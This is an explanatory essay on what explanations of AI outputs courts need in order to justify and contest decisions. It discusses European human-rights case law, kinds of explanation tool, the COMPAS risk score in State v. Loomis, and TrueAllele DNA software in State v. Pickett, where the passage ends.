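# Explaining AI outputs in court: what judges and litigants need in order to justify and contest decisions

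## What judges must justify and what an AI explanation can offer

Courts in many countries now use the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI). A program may match a voice recording to a suspect, estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, forecast how a case will end or draft part of a judgment. Most legal systems require judges to give reasons for their decisions, and many let the losing side appeal. Much of this software is opaque, meaning that its users cannot tell how it gets from input to output, either because the maker keeps this secret or because it is too complex. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what explanation (an account of how or why the system produced an output) a court needs before it relies on that output.

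Suppose a judge has to decide whether a defendant should wait for his trial in jail or at home. A program rates him as a high risk for failing to appear. Neither side disputes tests on thousands of past cases that found the program more accurate than judges, but nobody in the courtroom can say why it gave this man that rating. The judge is inclined to detain him and has to write a judgment. She can cite the rating, but would that justify the decision, in the sense of showing that the law and the evidence support it? If not, what kind of explanation would she need to add?

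### The duty to give reasons

The duty to give reasons is a court's legal obligation to state the grounds of fact and law on which it decides. In Europe it rests on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing. The article's text does not mention reasons. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where people bring complaints against states under the Convention, has read the duty into it. (Some people also have a separate right under European Union law to an explanation of an automated decision.)

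Two European Court of Human Rights cases against Spain, decided on the same day in 1994, show the minimum that judges must explain. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain*, a landlord sued to evict the applicant from his bar in Madrid over gaming machines that belonged to someone else. One of the applicant's defences was that the landlord had sued after the fifteen-year time limit. The first court found for the applicant on another ground, but the appeal court reversed the decision and ordered the eviction without mentioning the time limit. In *Hiro Balani v. Spain*, a Japanese watch company wanted a Spanish trade mark struck off the register because the company's own trade name, registered in 1951, was older. The mark's owner replied that she held another mark dating from 1934. Spain's Supreme Court ruled against her without mentioning the 1934 mark.

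The Strasbourg judges applied the same rule to both cases. A court need not answer every argument in detail, but an argument that would decide the case if it were correct requires a specific and express reply. The judges declined to say whether either argument was sound. They objected that nobody could tell from the silence whether the Spanish judges had overlooked the argument or rejected it, and if they had rejected it, why. Both rulings were eight votes to one. The dissenter, Judge Bernhardt, thought in *Hiro Balani* that the Supreme Court hardly needed to answer a question it had already answered in another case.

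The rule applies to the judge with the risk rating. Suppose the lawyer argues that the defendant missed his earlier hearings because he was in hospital, and that this would be enough to release him if accepted. The judge must answer that argument, and the rating doesn't provide an answer, however accurate the program is.

This kind of duty is mostly formal. The reviewing court checks that reasons exist and address the decisive points, but leaves it to the national courts to decide whether those reasons are correct. A substantive duty, like those in Brazil and Mexico, requires fuller and stronger reasoning. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes, in a discussion of legal search software, that Brazil's Constitution makes a judgment void if it gives no reasons. A drawback of the stricter duty is that litigants in both countries often appeal simply because they disagree with the reasoning.

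The line between the two is less sharp than the labels suggest, as *Mustafa Aydın v. Türkiye* (2025) shows. A Turkish court had convicted Aydın, a journalism student who worked for a news agency, of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. Its eighty-two-page judgment reproduced the indictment and the statements, listed the evidence under five headings, and then dealt with Aydın and six others in a single passage. That passage relied on telephone calls with the organisation's leaders but identified no such call by Aydın. He had argued that two calls with a friend were about meeting at a café called Afiş, not about hanging illegal banners (*afiş* in Turkish), and had submitted a photograph of the café. The trial court did not respond to this argument. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that his trial had been unfair, because a court must assess the evidence as well as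 list it, and its reasons for a criminal conviction must fit the individual defendant. It refused to decide whether the evidence was sufficient.

So even the European minimum requires the judge to use the law to connect the evidence in the case to the particular person. If a judgment relies only on a rating that places a defendant among people with similar records, it is open to the objection that Aydın made.

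The European Court of Human Rights has come closest to the problem of opaque software in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), which the Court's *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2025) summarises. Turkish courts treated use of the messaging application ByLock as proof of membership in a terrorist organisation, on the theory that only members used it. Yalçınkaya asked for the raw data, which the intelligence service had obtained, and for an independent examination of it. He also pointed out that for about two years anyone could download ByLock from public app stores. The Turkish courts did not answer these points. The Strasbourg judges accepted that a state may have legitimate reasons to withhold raw data, and that a defendant has no right to the whole of a huge electronic file. But they held that where the defence cannot test evidence at first hand, national courts must examine its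 integrity and reliability even more thoroughly. The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning applies fairly well to secret or very complex programs. Opacity added to what the national courts had to check and explain, but did not by itself rule the evidence out.

### Verdicts without reasons

A jury trial can be fair without stated reasons. In most European countries with a traditional jury, jurors answer "guilty" or "not guilty", or reply yes or no to a list of questions, and give no grounds. Article 6 permits this, but according to the Court's guide, the accused and the public must still be able to understand the verdict.

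The European Court of Human Rights accepts jury verdicts without reasons only if the accused can understand why they were convicted. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), it found that a trial had failed this test and was unfair. A Belgian jury had convicted Taxquet, one of eight defendants, of murdering a former minister. Only four of the thirty-two questions put to the jurors concerned him, and they were worded identically to the questions about the others. He could not tell from the indictment or the questions which evidence had counted against him, and he had no ordinary appeal. The court had earlier rejected a similar complaint by Maurice Papon because the French jury in his case had answered 768 questions, which were precise enough to show the basis for his conviction. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), it again accepted an unreasoned verdict because other safeguards in the trial let the accused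 understand it, although some of the judges dissented.

European law therefore allows a decision-maker whose reasoning nobody can follow, as long as the surrounding procedure makes the result intelligible. Precise questions and the presiding judge's directions to the jurors can do this, and a wide right of appeal helps. The jury is only a partial precedent for using opaque software in court. Unlike a program, jurors have sat through the trial and heard both sides, and the law gives them the decision. A program informs a professional judge, who is expected to give reasons under the Convention.

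### Who needs to know what

According to the Court's guide, reasons show the parties that the court has heard them, which makes an unwelcome result easier to accept. They also oblige judges to rely on objective arguments and allow the losing party to appeal effectively. Legal scholars often group such purposes under legitimacy (the public can see that the court decides by law rather than preference), transparency (outsiders can follow the decision) and accountability (someone can check the judge's use of power). *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that reasons given afterwards partly make up for people's inability to watch their officials decide in real time.

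These purposes serve different people, who would want to know different things about the risk rating. The judge needs to know when to distrust it, for instance whether the tests covered defendants like this one and whether someone typed in his record correctly. An explanation helps her only sometimes. Research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, discussed in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026), found that explanations reduce overreliance on AI when they make an output much easier to check, or when people have an incentive to engage with the task. A long technical account that a busy judge cannot verify may have no effect on her trust in the rating, or may increase it.

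The defendant needs something to challenge, such as a false entry in his record, a factor that the law forbids, or an inference that does not hold for him. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge an output or a decision on its merits, and it depends on time, money and access to the program as much as on any explanation. The appeal judges need a record of the rating and how much weight it carried, because without one they cannot tell whether an error in the program affected the result. Members of the public need to know that the court uses such a program, what it counts, and whether it would treat the next defendant in the same way, but they mostly have no use for the arithmetic.

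One document will rarely satisfy all its readers. The detail an expert witness wants can obscure the point the defendant needs, and a long document can still lack reasoning, as the eighty-two pages in Aydın's case showed.

### Two distinctions about reasons

Philosophers of science distinguish how someone reaches a conclusion (the context of discovery) from how they defend it (the context of justification). Legal theorists have long applied this distinction to judges, who may start from a hunch and find the statute later. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) extends it to software. He argues that the usual technical explanation of an AI output belongs to discovery because it describes the system's inner logic, while law needs "justifiability", a defence of the result by legal, procedural and social norms. In one of his credit-scoring examples, an applicant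 learns that his age of 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal. This explains part of the calculation, but not whether a lender may hold his age against him.

The other distinction is between justifying and motivating reasons. A justifying reason supports a decision, whether or not the person who decided acted on it. A motivating reason is one that person did act on. If the judge detains the defendant because he has missed two hearings, the missed hearings are both kinds of reason. If she detains him because his manner annoyed her, and then cites the missed hearings in her written decision, they are only a justifying reason. Drawing on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) observe in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people seldom care about the exact mental process behind a human decision and want to know whether someone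 can defend it. Legal theorists still disagree about whether judges owe the parties their motivating reasons.

The European Court of Human Rights takes a middle course. It accepts only the reasons that the national court itself gave, but it does not inquire into what the judges were thinking. In *Mustafa Aydın*, the Turkish government cited the defendant's appearance on a television programme as supporting evidence. The Court rejected this argument because the trial court had not used that evidence in its assessment. A reason that someone else supplies afterwards cannot replace a missing one, however sensible it is. The same would presumably apply if a software company offered a respectable ground for the rating after the judgment. For that ground to count, the judge would need to have given it in the judgment as their own.

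### What explanation tools produce

Computer scientists have built many methods for explaining AI outputs, and they yield quite different things. An invented scoring rule makes the differences visible. Suppose the program in the bail case computes

score = 10 + 15 × (missed hearings) + 20 (if no fixed address) + 10 (if under 25)

and calls any score of 60 or more a high risk. The defendant has missed two hearings, has no fixed address and is 22 years old. His score is 10 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 70.

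A rule like this is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. The defendant's lawyer can redo the sum, spot a wrong entry and object to the use of age. Most modern systems are far larger, so engineers use separate tools to describe them from outside.

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. Here the missed hearings contribute 30 points, the lack of an address 20 and youth 10. These shares depend on whom the tool compares the defendant with. In this case, it compares him with someone who has none of the three features. If it instead compares him with a typical defendant who has missed one hearing, the share for missed hearings drops to 15, even though the defendant and the program are unchanged.

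A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the output. With a fixed address, the defendant would have scored 50 and avoided the high rating, and he might be able to get one by moving in with his sister. With one fewer missed hearing he would have scored 55, but he cannot undo a missed hearing. Researchers use the term "actionable recourse" for advice that a person can act on. Counterfactuals can also leave out factors that contributed to the score. If the defendant had been 25, he would have scored 60, which is still high risk, so a tool that looks for a single change that would lower the rating will not list age. A lawyer who wants to argue that the court may not hold the defendant's youth against him would see from the attribution, but not from the counterfactual, that age raised his score.

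Any of these explanations can be general or case-specific. A general explanation describes how the program treats everyone, such as "Each missed hearing adds 15 points." A case-specific one describes a single result, such as "His missed hearings added 30 points." Górski links case-specific explanations to direct action by the person concerned. General explanations suit someone who wants to know whether courts should use the program at all.

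An explanation from outside the system may be unfaithful, meaning that it sounds plausible but doesn't report what actually produced the output. Suppose the real program is a large neural network with hundreds of inputs, and the sum above is only a surrogate, a simple model that an explanation tool has built to imitate the network. (LIME, a widely used tool, works with surrogates.) Both give the defendant a score of 70. The surrogate attributes 20 of those points to his lack of a fixed address, but the network's score depended on the district where the police arrested him, where many people without a fixed address live. His lawyer finds him a room and runs the program again with the new address, but the score is still 70 because the explanation identified the wrong cause.

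Kolářová and Schmude hold that nobody can verify an explanation of a complex model against the real decision process, because the opacity that made people want an explanation also prevents them from checking it. That seems right for the whole process but is too strong for single claims. The lawyer in the example caught a false claim by rerunning the program, which she could do only because she had access to it. Language models pose a version of the same problem. They can write out readable reasoning steps before they answer, but *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that such methods are often unreliable and often fail to capture the reasons for an output.

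Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not give a court the kind of reason it needs. Legal reasons are defeasible, meaning they hold unless an exception applies. Missed hearings, for instance, suggest that a defendant will not turn up, unless he missed them because he was in hospital. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* makes the failure to capture such exceptions a central criticism of feature-importance scores, which were not designed for decisions that must withstand an opponent's challenge. In the example, the missed hearings contribute 30 points whatever caused them, because the formula does not account for a hospital stay.

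### Where an AI output enters a case

How much this matters depends on how the output is used in the case. It can be evidence of a past fact, such as whose voice is on a recording. That question has a correct answer, other evidence may confirm or contradict the output, and experimenters can test the method on recordings whose speakers they know. The parties will argue about whether the method works and whether it was applied properly in this case.

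A risk score predicts future behavior and informs a decision in which the judge has some discretion. It is harder to check in the individual case. If the judge detains the defendant, the defendant cannot fail to appear, so nobody will learn whether the score was right.

The output may instead be a prediction of how a court will decide. This can help a lawyer decide whether to settle, but it is an odd basis for a judge's decision, because the failure of most similar claims does not show that this one should fail. Earlier decisions do bind or guide judges in many legal systems, but through their reasoning and their resemblance to the new case, which a percentage alone does not convey.

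A chatbot that drafts part of a judgment supplies plenty of reasons in legal language. But the reader cannot tell from the text whether the judge weighed those reasons or just signed the draft, or whether the authorities cited exist.

In each of these roles, the software is a decision-support system, which informs the judge but formally leaves the decision to them. When judges hardly ever depart from its recommendations, those recommendations start to work like rulings, and litigants have a greater need for reasons they can contest.

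### Three answers to the judge's question

Some lawyers and researchers think that a court should not rely on an output unless people can understand how the system produced it. They argue that a judge cannot take responsibility for a step she cannot follow, and that a defendant who cannot see which factors were used cannot object to an unlawful one. In the bail case, they would want an interpretable model, or at least for the defence to be told how the program works. Critics reply that judges have no training in machine learning, that more technical detail may leave everyone less clear about the decision, and that the outside tools give only approximations. Even seeing the full formula would not settle whether the law allows a judge to count youth against a defendant.

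Others ask only for proven reliability. Courts have always depended on methods that judges could not reconstruct, from laboratory chemistry to medical diagnosis. On this view, the parties are protected if independent people have measured the method's error rates on cases like theirs. The bail judge could then cite the rating together with its error rates. Kolářová and Schmude want much more than this for most decisions about people, but they accept that aggregate performance is central where there is an objective truth to test against, as in medical imaging. This approach is harder to apply where the output depends on contested values, or where no later event can show who was right. *Ruiz Torija* also requires an answer to the particular argument that a defendant has made, which an average does not provide, however good it is.

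The remaining view is that a court owes the parties good stated reasons, and that the machine's internal workings matter little. Górski takes this view of credit decisions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications, as we expect of human decision-makers. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) favours explanations built from claims and exceptions, because litigants can understand and dispute them. A project described in the University of Bergen's *LEXplain explained* is studying how software could support this "justificatory explainability" in public administration. On this view, the bail judge would set out the missed hearings and the missing address, deal with the point about the hospital, and detain the defendant only if those reasons sufficed without the rating. Opponents worry that this standard is too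 easy to meet, because anyone with legal training, and by now any good language model, can write respectable reasons for a result reached on other grounds. The judgment would read the same even if the program had reacted to the district where the police arrested the defendant.

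## State v. Loomis: a secret risk score at sentencing

Judge Scott Horne of La Crosse County, Wisconsin, faced a real decision much like the invented bail judge's when he sentenced Eric Loomis. Loomis's appeal against the sentence became the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and said he had only driven the car afterwards. The state charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Under a plea agreement, he admitted two of the less serious ones, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The state dropped the other three but "read them in", which in Wisconsin allows the judge to weigh them at sentencing, up to the maximum for the admitted offences, in this case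 seventeen and a half years.

Before the sentencing, officials wrote a presentence report and attached a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that scores offenders using their criminal file and an interview. Northpointe (now equivant) built it to help corrections staff with placement, supervision and treatment. The assessment showed the risks of pretrial, general and violent reoffending as three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, and Loomis scored high on all three. Officials warned in the presentence report that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the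 crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Northpointe treats the calculation as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how it weighed the answers or turned them into scores. Loomis could see the bar chart of his scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers. The answers recorded twelve arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole. At a later hearing, the defence expert David Thompson testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

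### What Loomis argued and what the justices held

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check its accuracy, it described a group rather than him as an individual, and it took his gender into account.

For his argument about accuracy, Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed the death penalty partly on information that was not disclosed to the defence. A plurality of the US Supreme Court found that this denied due process. The Wisconsin justices thought Loomis was better off because he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, could correct any wrong answer in it, and could argue from other facts that the score was too high.

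This is the least convincing part of the judgment, because checking the answers does not check the calculation. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, recount how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, lost his chance of parole after an error in the data for his COMPAS score. He noticed the error only after the refusal, and could not get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the error had affected the score.

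The justices had more sympathy for the complaint about group data. They agreed that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a high-risk individual, and that a sentence determined by the score might be unconstitutional. But they thought the score gave the judge useful information when it was one factor among several. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about a tenth of cases.

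Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. The justices thought either use was acceptable because men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored gender would misstate the risk for both. They added that Loomis had not proved that Judge Horne himself relied on gender. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, which might have been harder to answer.

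The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Loomis but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. A judge may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determinative factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. By 2016 Kentucky already required sentencing judges to consider risk assessments, and several other states required or allowed them, so a complete ban would have gone against the trend.

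The court read the record generously when it applied these limits to Loomis. Judge Horne had named the risk assessment among his grounds for refusing probation, which comes close to the forbidden use. The justices relied on his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned the score. Still, the judge was describing his own motivating reasons after the event, and no one could check his account.

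Judge Horne also said that the score had reinforced the view he had already formed from Loomis's record. But according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the scores are based largely on criminal history, so part of that reinforcement probably came from counting the same arrests and failed periods of supervision twice. Without the score's weights, nobody in the courtroom could tell how large that part was.

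### What the warnings supplied

After *Loomis*, any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment had to include written warnings that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk. The report also had to warn that the tool compares defendants with a national sample, that nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe developed it for corrections decisions, not sentencing. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) noted that the developer himself had made this last point.

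These cautions are sensible, but a judge cannot do much with them, because she learns that the score may be wrong but not in which direction or by how much for the defendant in front of her. The research the justices reviewed was no more helpful. A New York study reported 71% accuracy. A 2007 report for California's prison service found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, and a 2010 study for the same service found that the general scale met the usual standard but the violence scale did not.

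It would have been more useful to tell judges specifically that COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin (2018) points this out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* and suspects that many judges do not know it. A judge who knows this can factor in the seriousness of the crime herself without worrying about counting it twice.

The warnings gave Loomis general arguments that every other defendant in the state could also make, but no information about his own score. He needed the weights, or at least a way to rerun the calculation with a corrected answer, and a description of the people COMPAS had compared him with.

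Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote to clarify that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, because reliance would violate due process. That distinction is hard to enforce when the only evidence of how much weight a judge gave the score is what the judge chooses to write.

Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would give an appeal court more to review than the standard warnings do. But trial judges would struggle to assess a formula that the state's highest court could not get explained. Abrahamson complained that the justices had not understood COMPAS. At the oral argument they repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief.

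### Working out the formula from outside

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, Florida. Northpointe's guide gave an equation for the violence score in which each additional year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. People with no earlier record should get the minimum score for their age, so if the equation were right, the lowest scores should fall in a straight line with age. The researchers instead found a curve that falls steeply up to the early twenties and then more and more gently.

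ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores even after allowing for age and criminal history. But its analysis sorted ages into three broad bands, and Black defendants in the Broward data are younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants, so an effect of youth could look like an effect of race. ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, a result that the Wisconsin justices cited. Rudin and colleagues showed that a rule using only age produces the same kind of gap, of about ten percentage points. They did not show that COMPAS is unbiased, and could not have done so without its formula.

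Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe, and Rudin and colleagues quote them in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). They said that the equation was an informal description for practitioners, that the researchers had counted charges where COMPAS counts arrests, and that every agency that uses the tool already has full access to its variables and scoring. When the researchers redid the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between COMPAS scores and criminal history, which weakens their earlier suggestion that COMPAS depends on criminal history surprisingly little.

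The point about access is less persuasive. The justices did not learn whatever Wisconsin's corrections department knew, and the department's access did not extend to the defendant. According to the rejoinder, the company was by then trying to make the model public under a patent.

### One high score explained three ways

Suppose COMPAS gives a 20-year-old man a high score for violence. An earlier 2018 version of the article by Rudin and colleagues contains a conjectured formula for how age enters that score, with a different line for each range of ages:

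age 20: −0.205 × 20 + 1.815 = −2.285

age 40: −0.040 × 40 − 2.166 = −3.766

The difference is about 1.48 points. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) studies the same county and adds five points to every score to make the numbers positive. On that scale, the average is 2.44 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 0.86. If the young man scores 4.0, a man of 40 with otherwise identical inputs would score about 2.5, so youth accounts for nearly all of the gap between the young man's score and the average.

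A court could explain Loomis's score with feature attribution or with statistics about people with similar scores, or it could replace the score with an ordinary reason for the sentence. The reoffending rate and the probation record in the table are invented.

| Explanation | What the judge could write | What the defendant could challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: youth adds 1.48 points compared with a man of 40 | "His score is high mainly because he is 20." | Whether the court may hold his age against him |
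| Group statistics: police arrested 60 of 100 people with similar scores within two years | "Most people with his score are arrested again." | Whether those people resemble him, and whether anyone has tested the tool in his state |
| Sentencing reason: he broke the terms of his probation four times | "He has not kept to supervision before, so probation is unlikely to work." | Whether the breaches happened, how serious they were, and whether closer supervision would work |

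Few judges would want to sign the statement about the young man's age, which is a good reason to give the defence the attribution. The group statistics help a judge decide how much to trust the tool in general. But the young man may be one of the forty, and he can still object, as Loomis did, that the figure describes other people.

An appeal court expects to see the probation record, and citing it satisfies the rule in *Loomis*, but it does not explain the score. The judge could have given the same reason when sentencing a man whom COMPAS rated as low risk. If the words "high risk" made her more severe and she then looked in the file for support, she has given a justifying reason and left out a motivating one. To contest both reasons, the defendant needs the attribution as well as the stated reason.

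### When disclosure reveals a bad reason

Even if Northpointe published everything, the court would still have to decide how to treat a defendant's youth. Stevenson and Slobogin analysed 4,020 Broward cases from 2013 and 2014 and found that age alone explains 57% of the variation in the violence score. Criminal history explains about 20%, and gender and race together explain about 10%. Eighteen-year-olds score on average twice as high as forty-year-olds. Age explains less of the variation in the general score, at 27%.

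Rudin and colleagues object that studies of this kind leave out many of the tool's inputs, so age may be standing in for something else, such as unemployment. Stevenson and Slobogin concede the possibility but think it makes little practical difference, since young people get much higher scores either way. That answer is good enough for a judge who wants to know whom the tool affects, but weaker for one who wants a faithful explanation of what the program computed.

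In sentencing law, youth is often a reason for leniency. The US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed under 18 in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), and in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) it barred mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles. In both cases it reasoned that the young are less to blame. Many states extend some leniency to people in their early twenties. But young people reoffend more, so a judge who aims to prevent crime by locking people up may see youth as a reason for a longer sentence.

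Courts also differ in how they treat age. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about sixty studies, in which older offenders got longer sentences in 40% of the studies and shorter ones in 57%. Wisconsin judges may pursue retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation and the removal of dangerous people from society, so a defendant's age can count both for and against them in the same sentencing decision.

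A judge who knows that youth raised a defendant's risk score can weigh the higher risk against the lower blame that also comes with youth. If the judge sees only the words "high risk", he may take them as a comment on the defendant's character and blame the defendant more for being young, which no theory of punishment supports. In *Huckaby v. Florida* (1977), a trial judge accepted that a murderer's mental illness reduced his blame but sentenced him to death partly because the killing was so cruel. Florida's Supreme Court reversed the sentence because the illness had caused the cruelty. Stevenson and Slobogin fear that secret scores lead judges to make the same mistake without noticing.

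Publishing the formula does not solve the problem. Stevenson and Slobogin examined eight tools with public formulas and found that each gives age at least as much weight as a comparable measure of criminal history. They therefore want every assessment to show which factors contributed most to the defendant's score.

Other inputs besides age are also doubtful. Karp (2023) argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that the First Amendment bars courts from sentencing people for their abstract beliefs, and that factors in general risk tools lack the necessary connection to the offence. The COMPAS questionnaire also includes a question about how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage, which is close to asking whether he is poor. Lawyers can dispute such questions only if they know which ones affect the score.

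### The case for models a judge can read

Rudin thinks courts should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her main argument is that a separate explanation may not match the model it describes. If it agrees with the model for 90% of defendants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and nobody in court can tell which group a defendant is in. Like the surrogate in the bail example, it can also give the wrong cause, such as a defendant's race when the model uses only age and past crimes, which are correlated with race in the data. An interpretable model avoids this mismatch because it needs no separate explanation.

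Rudin calls the usual reply, that simple models predict less well, a myth for data made up of a modest number of meaningful facts, and the evidence on reoffending supports her. In their rejoinder, she and her colleagues print a complete model that a computer derived from data. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 19 or 20, or is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin says a three-rule model of this type is as accurate as COMPAS. Justice Abrahamson had cited a similar result from 2014, in which a model using four facts about each offender did as well.

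A small model is also less exposed to clerical mistakes. Rudin supposes that staff enter 1% of answers wrongly and that COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, so about 73% of assessments (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) would contain at least one error. That overstates the problem because, as equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) pointed out, most of the questions concern an offender's needs and do not affect the risk score. The violence score uses at most 26 of the answers, which lowers the figure to about 23%. For the short rule, which uses three facts, it would be 3%.

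Rudin and colleagues printed the short rule to show that people can criticise a model they can read, not to recommend that courts adopt it. The rule is open to criticism because it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a 19-year-old woman or, oddly, an 18-year-old man with the same record. Loomis spent years arguing about whether and how COMPAS used his gender. If the court had used this rule instead, he could have gone straight to the legal question of whether a court may use a prediction that depends on gender.

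These comparisons date from 2014 to 2020 and concern short lists of facts about offenders, so they provide little evidence about whether a simple model could replace a large one that compares voices or reads documents. Matching COMPAS's accuracy is also a modest achievement, since COMPAS was wrong about three times in ten in the New York study. The obstacle to simple models in criminal justice seems to be commercial because, as Rudin notes, it is hard to charge for a rule that a judge could memorise.

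### Criminal and civil cases

Porębski (2024), in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, accepts Rudin's conclusion for criminal law but not for every court. He distinguishes interpretable models, opaque models with an approximate explanation added afterwards, and opaque models with no adequate explanation. He would keep the third kind out of judicial decisions because parties and higher courts must be able to learn the grounds of a decision. For criminal cases he would allow only interpretable models, excluding any that are simple in theory but too large to follow, such as a decision tree with 10,000 branching points. An approximate explanation might be enough in civil cases.

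Porębski reasons that speed matters less than the rights of the defence in criminal cases, because a criminal court can imprison people and its procedure exists partly to protect them from the state. Civil courts mostly settle disputes about money, and the parties have a stronger interest in a quick result. Poland already makes a similar distinction for online hearings, which it has widely allowed in civil cases since 2020 but restricted in criminal ones. Porębski adds that criminal courts must resolve lasting doubts in favour of the accused. If nobody can remove a doubt about how a program works, the defendant may be entitled to the benefit of that doubt, and in an extreme case to an acquittal.

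That last argument fits evidence of guilt, such as the output of DNA software, better than a sentencing score, and Loomis had already pleaded guilty. He also argued that COMPAS would fail the test for scientific evidence at a trial, but the Wisconsin justices declined to consider this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The argument from severity does cover his case, since the score may have helped send him to prison.

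Civil cases can also have severe consequences. Porębski writes that breaking civil law leads at most to financial liability, but the applicant in *Ruiz Torija* lost his bar in a civil case, and civil courts in many countries decide who keeps a home or looks after a child. An approximate explanation may be no more acceptable for a parent in a custody case than for a defendant facing prison.

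## State v. Pickett: the source code behind DNA evidence

Loomis never learned how COMPAS turned his answers into a score. Five years later, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered the state to let a defendant examine the source code of a secret program. The program produced evidence of guilt rather than a prediction, and prosecutors wanted to use that evidence at a murder trial.

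In April 2017, two police officers in an unmarked car saw two men walk up to a group in Jersey City, raise handguns and fire. One person died, and a bullet wounded a ten-year-old girl in a passing vehicle. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara a few blocks away. Along Pickett's route, police found a revolver and a ski mask. Ordinary DNA analysis showed that Pickett was the main source of two specimens from the mask, but the samples from the guns did not meet the laboratory's criteria. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, which analyzed it with its TrueAllele program. The program linked Pickett to both the revolver and the mask, but did not link Ferrara to anything.

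### What a likelihood ratio means

DNA analysts compare people at a set of standard locations on the chromosomes. At each location a person has two variants, called alleles, one from each parent. When a sample comes from one person, an analyst can read off the alleles and compare them with the suspect's. A mixture superimposes several people's alleles, and in very small samples some alleles go undetected (drop-out) while stray ones appear (drop-in). Programs like TrueAllele model these effects and report a likelihood ratio:

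LR = probability of the data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person did instead

Suppose a DNA sample from one person shows only allele A at one location, and A makes up 10% of the alleles there in the population. The suspect has A and B, so if he left the sample, B must have dropped out. Suppose also that each allele has a 30% chance of dropping out.

Suspect: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

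Unrelated person: (0.01 × 0.91) + (0.18 × 0.21) = 0.047

LR = 0.21 ÷ 0.047 ≈ 4.5

The second line combines the 1% of people who have two copies of A with the 18% who have A and something else. A ratio of 4.5 is weak evidence, but ratios from independent locations multiply. Twenty locations at 4.5 each would give about 12 trillion.

Changing the assumed chance of drop-out from 30% to 1%, with the same DNA, lowers the ratio at the first location to 0.84, which counts slightly against the suspect being the source. Twenty such locations would give 0.03. Real programs estimate such quantities from the data, so their results would not change this much, but the programs also contain many more assumptions. Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, wrote that systems of this type have dozens or hundreds of parameters.

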